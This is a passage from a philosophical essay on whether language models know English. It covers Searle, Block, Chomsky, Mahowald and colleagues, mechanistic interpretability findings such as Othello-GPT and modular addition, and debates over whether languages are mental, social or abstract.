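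Searle's second answer is better than his first. Something inside a person can do what the person cannot. A man's immune system can recognise a virus he has never heard of, so his ignorance of Chinese does not prove that nothing in him understands it. But Searle is right that this possibility gives us no reason to think that something in him does. Such a reason would have to come from how the system works, and all we learn from the story is that it follows rules.

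The story also makes the rules seem simpler than they would be. Suppose the man had to follow the calculations of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each token of his reply would take roughly one multiplication per weight, or more than two hundred years at one multiplication a second. This makes it harder to trust a judgement about the whole system that comes from picturing a man with some slips of paper, though it does not refute the argument, because Searle can give the man all the time he needs.

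### A machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list, whereas Searle's man follows rules. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block supposes that a large team writes down every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each new remark, it finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and again types the next line.

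This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man seems brilliant until one learns how he does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He allows that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, so the process need not be human.

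*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept, because Block stipulates that the machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types.

A bigger problem for anyone who wants to compare the machine with a chatbot is its size. Block considers the objection that there might be 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them. The list would then need

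(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a good defence of his argument, but it also means that his machine is a poor description of anything engineers have built. A network with a trillion (10¹²) weights has no room for such a list. A study of GPT-2 also found that while its sequences of up to four words often came from its training text, most of its longer ones were new. A model must therefore compute most of its replies, though it may do so in a shallow way.

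### Formal and functional competence

One way to judge how shallow a model is would be to test its grammar separately from the other abilities that language use requires. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is mastery of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use the language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people think. Neither term means the same as Chomsky's "competence", because Mahowald and colleagues do not try to separate what speakers know from how they perform.

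They count knowledge of word meanings, and of how these combine, as formal competence, and general knowledge about the things that words describe as functional competence. Grasping what a sentence says can therefore involve both. For example, models can recognise the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but some had trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, so do the semantics.

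The case for separating understanding from linguistic competence comes from the human brain. Scans show that a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or listen to music. Other areas process these, even when the problem is given in words. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, may still be able to play chess, do sums and handle complicated social situations.

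Aphasia shows that thought can survive without language. Language models raise the opposite possibility, language without thought. People with semantic dementia, the closest human parallel, can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual color of a pumpkin, and they struggle even when tested with pictures. Together, the two conditions support a distinction between language and thought in humans. They do not show that a machine must keep the two separate, and Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system with a different design could behave the same way.

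They conclude that fluent text does not prove good reasoning, and that bad reasoning does not prove that a model has failed to learn the language. Both mistakes are easy to make because, until recently, only people spoke fluently.

### The verdict of 2024 and the models of 2026

In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was poor at adding three-digit ones. Models sometimes lost track of a situation, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Some researchers had claimed that models could work out what a character in a story believes, but the claim failed when others added simple controls, such as telling the character where the hidden object was.

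That verdict is now out of date, most clearly for reasoning. Millière and Buckner (2026) report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and on general and professional exams.

The evidence on how well models use context is older and less favorable. The models that Laban and colleagues tested in 2025 did much worse when a task was given in pieces over several turns than all at once, though newer models may do better.

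Functional competence may therefore still be uneven, but at a much higher level, since some models now match people on tests of advanced mathematics while an earlier one was poor at adding three-digit numbers. Mahowald and colleagues allowed that language models might reach this level, but expected that next-word prediction alone would not be enough and that developers would need to add specialised training and outside tools. Developers have since added both. Their more speculative claim, that models would need or benefit from separate mechanisms for language and thought, remains unresolved.

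### Descartes's test

Descartes accepted that someone could build a machine that uttered words, even words that fit what was being done to its body, but he denied that it could reply sensibly to every remark. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, explains that Descartes was proposing a test for a mind. Descartes trusted the test because he thought that no mechanism could pass it, and that anything that did must therefore be more than a mechanism.

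Language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Their success removes Descartes's reason for treating the use of language as proof of a mind, since it shows that a mechanism can do what he thought only a mind could. His standard therefore can't establish that the models have minds. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) takes its title from Chomsky's account of Descartes, and notes that machines can now imitate the use of language that people once treated as evidence of thought.

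Chomsky made Descartes's observation part of linguistics in 1966, under the name "the creative aspect of language use". As Carchidi sets it out, ordinary speech has three features at once:

- It is unbounded, since speakers can produce and understand endlessly many new sentences.
- It is free of stimulus control. Surroundings may prompt a remark but do not cause it, so a person who sees a red chair may say "red", "chair", "I'm tired" or nothing.
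- It is appropriate. What people say fits the situation, and others find it coherent.

Chomsky was puzzled that speech can be both free, unlike a fixed reflex, and appropriate, unlike random words. He thought human science might be unable to explain how people choose what to say, so his followers study only the system that makes the choice possible. Carchidi argues that those who offer language models as theories of human language have overlooked this problem. In his view, the models do not use language in Descartes's sense and do not explain its creative aspect. He also thinks they do not justify giving up the distinction between competence and performance, which linguists adopted to cope with the problem.

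One of the 2026 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that language models are the first viable scientific models of the creative aspect, because they produce fluent speech that suits the situation and give researchers definite mechanisms to investigate.

The two sides are partly talking about different features of language use. Models do produce new sentences without any obvious limit, and their replies are usually appropriate. The commentary is right that these abilities, once thought beyond explanation, now have at least one possible explanation, although people may produce language quite differently. That explanation does not extend to freedom from stimulus control. Given the same prompt, a network assigns the same probabilities to the next token, and the software then picks one, often at random. The output results from a mixture of determination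 and chance, whereas Chomsky held that human speech is neither determined nor random.

But it is unclear what evidence shows that human speech is neither. Chomsky's main evidence, in his criticism of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, was that nobody can predict what a person will say from the surroundings, and that psychologists identify the "stimulus" only after hearing the response. Nobody can predict a chatbot's reply to a new question either, without running the model. Anyone can read the chatbot's whole stimulus in the prompt, whereas no one can list everything that affects a person, but that might mean only that people are harder to study. Carchidi's point about freedom is strongest for readers who already believe, for other reasons, that people's choices of words have no sufficient cause.

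### "What counts is use!"

Lupyan thinks linguists lost sight of what language is for. He argues that speakers aim to do things with language, such as work out what others are thinking, coordinate with them, or persuade them to act. If a model can do these things well enough to pass a Turing test without conforming to Chomsky's current theory of syntax, he counts that against the theory. He asks whether we should believe that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users cannot tell competent language from parroting.

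He also describes an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 tried to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Linguists have often used this skill to separate grammar from meaning. Participants rated GPT-5's sentences about as meaningless as those written by people.

Lupyan compares the sceptics to people in a Terry Bisson short story in which bears discover fire. Someone could insist that bears are not the sort of animal that can control fire, so the bears' fire must not be real. Or they could ask whether they had been wrong about bears, or about what controlling fire takes.

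The number of people who use a chatbot is weak evidence that it understands language. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, and people who use a chatbot for months to write code, plan journeys and settle arguments test it much harder.

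Block's imaginary machine shows that using language well cannot be the definition of intelligence, but since nobody could build the machine, it does not show that using language well is poor evidence of intelligence. A real system that uses language well across a wide range of subjects cannot be relying on a list of stored replies, so it must be doing something richer. Lupyan's test is therefore a good test of the ability to use language appropriately, which is what matters on the social view. It also gives some support to the claim that a model grasps what sentences mean, but for that claim it is worth looking inside the model as well.

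### Understanding by degrees

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) examine the internal workings of language models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from an idea common among philosophers, that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways in which the same thing can be presented. Researchers found a direction in the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and that reached full strength only for that bridge. The direction also affects what the model writes. When the researchers held activity along it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what its own physical form was, Claude replied that it was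 the Golden Gate Bridge.

**Facts.** A model understands the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts and tracks how those facts change. The main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Discs change colour when the opponent surrounds them, so the list of moves does not directly show who owns which square. The researchers left every game with a certain opening, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data, and the model still made legal moves in those games. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model's internal activity recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers altered this record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

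**Principles.** A model has principled understanding if it finds a rule that connects many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The network first memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all the new ones right. Inside, the researchers found that it treated numbers as rotations of a circle. In simplified form, it gave each possible answer c to a + b the score

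score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five values of k. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes every cosine equal to 1, the highest possible value. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998, which is too close. Larger values of k separate neighbouring answers better but also favour some distant ones, and only the right answer does well on all five.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side in language models, including memorised text, crude shortcuts and general rules, and they do not conclude that models understand as people do. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that put the total near 92 and another that found its last digit, 5. In tests of logic, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed the form of an argument, but others that responded to its content could override it. Models were less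 likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion was that some apples are institutions. A correct reply from a model therefore does not show whether a general rule or a shortcut produced it. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them in favour of a few simple principles.

This supplies what was missing from both the Chinese room and Block's machine, an account of what happens between question and answer. It will not satisfy Searle, who would say that a man could follow a rule about rotations, like any other formal rule, without understanding. Another problem is that the highest grade seems to include the pocket calculator, which also follows a general rule for addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network learned its rule from examples, while engineers gave the calculator its rule. But how a system got its rule seems to matter less than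 what it can do with it, and the tiny transformer could only add. A better reason to credit a large model with understanding is that it can use a concept in many ways, such as recognising the bridge in a photograph, answering a question about it in French, and noticing that a story set in 1900 should not mention it.

### The experience of meaning

None of this evidence shows whether a model experiences the meaning of what it reads. Searle's example is persuasive partly because readers can imagine being the man in the room and finding that the characters mean nothing to them. Nobody can imagine being a network in this way. A chatbot's descriptions of its experience are little help, because it learned from human writing how people describe reading. It could explain how "The receptionist opened the cabinet with the keys" seems to switch between two meanings even if it had not experienced the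 switch.

People can understand words without a noticeable experience of understanding them. A driver can slow down at a sign while thinking about dinner and remember nothing of it a minute later. If understanding always required such an experience, people would understand much less than they suppose. A defender of the requirement can reply that the driver is a conscious being who could have attended to the sign. The reader must then be capable of conscious attention, and a chatbot could fail that requirement while grasping and using English as well as anybody. Finding out whether it does fail would take a theory of which things are conscious, and more tests of its English would not provide one.

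## Do we have to choose one view of what a language is?

The cognitive, social and abstract views each count something different as knowing English. If only one is right about what a language is, only one of the three resulting questions about chatbots is worth asking. Chomsky thinks only the cognitive view gives linguists something they can study scientifically. His case rests largely on objections to public languages, such as English or Dutch considered as things people share.

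### Chomsky's objections to public languages

In *Knowledge of Language*, Chomsky called languages outside the mind E-languages ("E" for external). He complained that their borders are often political. People call Chinese one language, though its dialects differ about as much as the Romance languages do. The borders are also vague. Some German dialects are very close to Dutch dialects, yet their speakers cannot understand some other German dialects.

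A linguist could replace the everyday idea of English with a precise technical one, but only by ignoring many differences between speakers. Chomsky thought linguists gained nothing from this, because a full account of each speaker's I-language would already explain why she finds a sentence well formed and what she takes it to mean. He also thought the technical idea took linguists further from the mechanisms in the brain that produce speech. He concluded that E-languages are "mere artifacts", and that no fact makes a description of them right or wrong.

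Santana answers the objection that languages have vague boundaries by comparing dialects to colours, a comparison he takes from David Wiggins. Red shades into orange without a sharp line, but a ripe tomato is still red. Biologists also keep the idea of a species, though they have long had trouble defining it. Grindrod adds that linguists could replace the vague idea of a language with a sharper one that covers nearly the same cases. Or they could follow Millikan, who thinks that public language consists of many overlapping conventions that cluster in particular communities. These replies succeed. A village on the border makes it hard to count languages, but it casts no doubt on the fact that people in Amsterdam call a key a "sleutel" and people in Munich call it a "Schlüssel".

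Grindrod points out that an economist who studies wages in the North of England must decide, somewhat arbitrarily, where the North begins, but her study is still scientific. Santana notes that sociolinguists sometimes use social facts on purpose. Labov, for example, defined a speech community by the norms its members share rather than by how alike they sound. These points are a good defence of studying public languages. But whether "Give it me" is English may depend on a political choice about where to draw the line, so researchers who test a chatbot's English have to specify whose English they mean.

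According to Santana, Chomsky can say that I-languages explain every linguistic fact only if he doesn't count facts about communication and language change as linguistic. Historians of English, for example, describe the Great Vowel Shift, a change in how a whole population pronounced its vowels, and sociologists find that the children of immigrants to the United States almost always learn English. The philosopher Richard Heck replies that such facts depend on facts about individuals, so the individual facts should come first in explanation. Santana accepts that social facts probably reduce to psychological ones in principle, but denies that psychological facts must always explain social ones, since differences between communities explain why children acquire different I-languages.

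Chomsky could answer that a child's "community" is just a group of people with similar I-languages. That is true, but their similarity also needs explaining, and a plausible explanation is that each person learned by matching the others. Chomsky's own account idealises too, since no real speaker belongs to a uniform community like that of his ideal speaker.

Some of Chomsky's followers accept that public languages exist but deny that there can be a science of them. Stainton distinguishes three senses of "science". If it means only subjects like physics and chemistry, there is obviously no science of public languages. If it includes economics and epidemiology, the study of dialects is already one. The third sense covers subjects such as biology, and Chomsky's followers claim that their own work is a science in this sense. Yet their papers are full of statements about public languages, such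 as that verbs in Yup'ik, a language of Alaska, can agree with both subject and object. Stainton argues that if these statements are not meant literally, the field has made hardly any concrete discoveries in sixty years.

This reply is weaker than the others because a linguist can easily restate the claim about Yup'ik as a claim about the I-languages of the people she interviewed, with little loss of meaning.

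### Pluralism and its limits

I-languages may be worth studying even if public languages are too. Santana applies the same three criteria to every candidate for the name "language": it must exist in a form that scientists can study, be a main object of study for linguists, and be something we can reasonably call "language". He finds that mental, social and abstract candidates all pass. In his view, arguments that language is mental, social or abstract tend to be sound, while arguments that it is not one of these generally fail.

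The philosopher Michael Devitt, for instance, objects to the cognitive view by arguing that nobody would study horseshoes by examining the blacksmith's mind. Santana answers that scientists often use visible things as evidence of hidden ones, as physicists did when they looked at vapour trails in cloud chambers to learn about particles. Jerry Fodor dismissed languages conceived as mathematical objects because "nobody is remotely interested" in them. Santana replies that people who build language software are interested, since they want it to get the linguistic facts right and mostly don't care whether it does so the way people do.

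Santana puts two limits on his pluralism. First, linguists who study one kind of object should not ignore research on the others, because they would miss the connections between them. Second, a researcher has to say which kind of object a claim is about. Slips of the tongue are noise to someone who studies a community's norms, but they may be valuable evidence about how a mind produces speech. Posts on Twitter are direct evidence about language as a social object and less direct evidence about how people process it.

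Stainton is also a pluralist, but he thinks that linguists study one kind of thing with physical, mental, abstract and social facets, whereas Santana thinks that they study three kinds of thing. Stainton compares languages to the Canadian dollar and Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. A symphony is not inside anyone's head and has no location, but unlike a number, it depends on people. On Santana's view, "Does the chatbot know English?" can ask several different questions, whereas on Stainton's it is one question with several parts, and the answer may be "partly".

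### Is the question about machines merely verbal?

William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. His friends argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. Once those meanings were separated, there was nothing left to argue about. If "English" can mean three things, the argument about chatbots may also be about what a word means. Suzuki and Sugawara think the dispute over what language models can explain is "in part merely verbal", because the sides do not say what they mean by "model" and "explanation".

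One can test whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed words and seeing what disagreement remains. In the squirrel's case, none remains. With chatbots, people would still disagree about whether a model has a general rule for gaps or a collection of special cases, whether anything counts as a sanction for a chatbot, and whether a model's training gives its internal states the function of tracking the world. Definitions will not settle these questions. Experiments can answer some of them, and others depend on what beliefs and commitments are.

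Only the last step is verbal, when somebody who knows all these answers decides whether to call the model a "competent speaker of English". That choice can still matter, because people use the label for different purposes. A customer deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's reply needs a different answer from a neuroscientist deciding whether to use the model in place of a brain. Santana's second limit is therefore useful, since two people who state what they mean will soon find out whether they disagree.

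### Can one kind of competence exist without the others?

The three views are hard to keep apart because the things they describe are connected. For Lewis, a language is an abstract object that pairs sentences with meanings, and a convention makes it the language of a particular town. That convention consists largely of people's beliefs and preferences, so an account of the town's language involves abstract, social and mental objects.

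Stainton argues that even the abstract part of a natural language depends on human minds and bodies. Speakers hear different consonants in the middle of "writer" and "rider", even when the two are acoustically the same. They hear the same "t" in "two" and "stare", though the sounds are physically different. Any description of the sounds of English therefore has to mention how people hear them, whereas a mathematician can describe arithmetic without mentioning how people count.

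Even if only human beings could have created English, a machine without a human mind might still master it. What counts as green depends on human eyesight, but a scanner in a paint shop can sort green paints without eyes.

Scott Soames, a philosopher who holds an abstract view, imagines a Martian with a radically different brain who talks as we do and makes the same judgements about which sentences are grammatical, ambiguous or contradictory. Soames says the Martian speaks English. If it lived among us, it could also share our conventions without having any of the internal rules that Chomsky looks for. Conversely, a woman who invents a grammar, learns it thoroughly and never tells anyone would have an I-language but no convention, since a convention needs a group.

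Some of these accounts are harder to satisfy separately. Anyone with an I-language is related to an abstract language, the one her rules generate. It is also hard to see how a real system could take part in a community's talk without any internal competence, since nobody could build Block's list of replies. So if a chatbot uses English well, that is some evidence of internal competence, but only weak evidence that this competence is like ours.

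### A scientific model of English

Grindrod makes a proposal that does not require the chatbot to know English in any of these senses. He argues that a language model can serve as a scientific model of a public language. In this sense a model is something that scientists study in place of the thing they want to understand. His example, from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed, and that scientists used for fish in the Adriatic after the First World War:

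dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = bVP − mP

A pair of equations can describe how the numbers of predator and prey fish change. Prey multiply at a fixed rate and lose numbers when they meet predators, while predators gain numbers from those meetings and die at a fixed rate. The equations represent the fish but are not fish themselves, and one could likewise think that a language model represents English without speaking it.

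Equations alone do not determine what they represent. The economist Richard Goodwin used the same ones for employment and the workers' share of national income. A scientist therefore has to supply an interpretation, which Weisberg divides into four parts. This table illustrates them for the fish and for a language model:

| Part | What it settles | Fish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What each part of the model stands for | V stands for the number of prey | A pattern of internal activity stands for the convention that verbs agree with their subjects |
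| Scope | What the model covers and leaves out | Leaves out the age of the fish | Leaves out pronunciation |
| Dynamical fidelity | How close the results must be | Numbers within a tenth of the real ones | Prefers "The keys are" to "The keys is" about as reliably as speakers do |
| Representational fidelity | Whether the results must come about in the same way | Predators decline because prey are scarce | "Are" wins because the subject is plural |

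Grindrod wants more from a model than dynamical fidelity, which requires only that it produce realistic text. He argues that a system that merely predicts text does not explain why people write as they do. He hopes that a model's internal features will represent the conventions that govern usage. He thinks this is reasonable because a group's conventions must show up in what it says, and a model trains on a huge record of what a group has said. He accepts that models also learn much besides conventions, such as facts about geography, and he sets aside the commercial training that makes chatbots friendlier.

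The obvious difficulty is that nobody chooses what a weight in a neural network stands for, as Lotka and Volterra did for V. Grindrod replies that researchers can work out the assignment by examining finished models and revising their interpretation as they learn more. He expects grammatical relations to be spread over many parts of a network. A 2020 study of BERT by Christopher Manning and colleagues, quoted by Ladyman and Nefdt in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, supports this. The best single attention head matched the grammatical links between words only 34.5% of the time, against 26.3% for a crude rule of thumb. But some heads specialised in particular relations, sometimes very accurately.

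Much of the evidence Grindrod cites comes from probes. The interventions on number and gaps are better evidence of representational fidelity because they show that a model uses the information.

His proposal also leaves open whether the model is a speaker. A linguist documenting a rare language may have to rely on one informant to represent the whole community's speech, and that informant is both a sample of the language and a speaker of it. The proposal does show that linguists could learn about English from a language model even if the model understood nothing.

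### Is it only a model of its training text?

Some critics say that a language model represents only its training text. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, a compressed image that loses detail, and the computer scientist Csaba Veres prefers the name "corpus model". Grindrod replies that engineers consider a model that merely reproduces its training text a failure. They hold some text back, test the model on it during training, and take worsening results as a sign that the model is memorising. He suggests thinking of English as having an "ultimate corpus" of all the texts that could be produced in it. On this view, a model is trained to predict the whole corpus from a small part of it.

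This answers the comparison with a JPEG, but only part of the criticism. The text that engineers hold back for testing usually comes from the same sources as the training text, so good results on it do not show that the model captures what families say at breakfast. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that a model inherits the biases of its corpus, but argue that it can still be an approximate model of a wider body of language. Similarly, a survey that reaches mostly older voters is still a survey of the electorate, though a poor one.

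*Language Models Model Language* avoids the problem by defining a language, as Mańczak did, as everything people say and write. A body of text is then a sample of the language itself, so a model of the text is a model of the language. The paper concedes that existing training text is unrepresentative and proposes choosing texts by their circulation and influence.

Mańczak's main principle was that frequency shapes language. The Latin verb "ambulare", to walk, wore down irregularly in everyday use into French "aller" and Italian "andare". In its rarer use for the gait of a horse, it stayed closer to the original, as in French "ambler". He also thought that rules and exceptions differ only in frequency, and that an error becomes a norm if enough people make it.

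These are good observations about how languages change, but the definition has awkward results. The totality of texts includes every language, so we need some other criterion to pick out English. It also contains the misspelling "recieve" many more times than some rare but correct words. Mańczak's followers can answer that the misspelling should be compared with "receive", which is more common still. That works for words people have already written, but a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one may both have a frequency of zero, as Chomsky showed with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". To tell them apart, we have to consider what people could say as well as what they have said. And if chatbots' replies count as things said and written, a model's own output becomes part of the language it models.

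The paper also relies on Mańczak's rule that linguists should prove an analysis by using it to produce language, as chemists prove what water consists of by making it from hydrogen and oxygen. It treats the success of language models as vindicating his account. But a model's fluency in English, like its fluency in computer code, does not show which analysis of the language, if any, the model is using.

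### Models without mechanisms

Ladyman and Nefdt argue that a language model can be more than a summary of existing text without being a copy of the mind. They think it can capture the modal structure of language, meaning facts about what is possible, what is necessary and what would happen if things were different. Scientific models often do this without identifying causes. Kepler's model of the solar system leaves out gravity, the force that keeps the planets in their orbits, but it puts Venus inside the Earth's orbit and so implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, like the Moon.

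They judge language models to be good models of their training text and decent but idealised models of language learning, since children learn from much less data. They are cautiously optimistic about language models as models of language itself. The evidence for this last judgement concerns three features of language that most linguists recognise: hierarchical structure, the way the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence, and the ability to imply more than one says. In one early experiment, a network trained to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time with up to four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb.

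Ladyman and Nefdt decline to say what a language is, which seems to break Santana's rule against agnosticism. They point out in defense that people built precise thermometers before anyone had a sound theory of temperature. The comparison is fair where linguists agree. The makers of thermometers could at least agree on which of two objects was hotter, and linguists of most schools agree that sentences have hierarchical structure. But where the schools disagree, as they do about silent copies, we can't check a model until someone says what it is supposed to be a model of.

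Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy and Kepler. The comparison partly supports Chomsky's followers, who use Ptolemy's epicycles as an example of prediction that explains nothing. Ladyman and Nefdt agree that language models do not yet reveal the causes of human speech. But even Ptolemy's model captured real regularities in how the planets appear from the Earth, or it could not have predicted their positions.

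### Real patterns

Futrell and Mahowald argue that grammatical subjects would still be real even if someone could explain every "are" and "is" that a speaker produced by listing what each of her neurons did, without mentioning subjects or verbs. They appeal to Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Dennett imagined aliens who predict human behaviour perfectly from atomic physics alone. The aliens can calculate that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they have no idea that the person wants coffee. Knowing what people want would let them make nearly the same predictions with far less work. For Dennett, a description that makes prediction this much easier picks out something real.

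The fraction 3227/555 illustrates the saving. It equals 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating for ever, so anyone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth digit after the decimal point is 4 without calculating the digits before it. Nobody knows of a similar pattern in the digits of pi. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that language models succeed because language resembles the fraction more than it resembles pi. Predicting text well requires a compact description of it, and "the verb agrees with its subject" is part of a compact description of English.

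On this account, brains and language models can share a structure without sharing a mechanism. A brain produces grammatical agreement using neurons, and a network does so using weights and activations. Both processes may be untidy, and it may be that neither contains anything that corresponds exactly to "subject". But if the same grammatical description predicts what both systems do, including what they would do with new sentences, the pattern it describes is present in both. Ladyman and Nefdt connect their idea of modal structure to real patterns, and Nefdt has developed a theory of linguistic structure along these lines.

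The account explains why linguists remain useful. Futrell and Mahowald hold that linguistic theory has already identified many of the most important real patterns in language, and that researchers who want to understand a language model will have to use or reinvent them. The account also makes pluralism less puzzling, because a grammar can be an abstract description that fits a community's usage, a speaker's judgements and a network's preferences at the same time.

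The drawback is that real patterns are easy to find. If most English verbs come straight after their subjects, "the verb agrees with the nearest noun" predicts English quite well with very little computation, so it describes a real pattern, as does "the verb agrees with its subject". Researchers still need interventions and sentences where the two rules predict different verb forms to find out which rule a model follows.

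The account also won't satisfy everyone who holds the cognitive view. Brains and models could share a pattern without building sentences by the same rules, which they would have to do to have the same I-language. The social view raises a different problem. A compact description of what people say when they make promises would predict many of their words, but as Kripke's sceptic would point out, it would not establish what any of them ought to do after making a promise.
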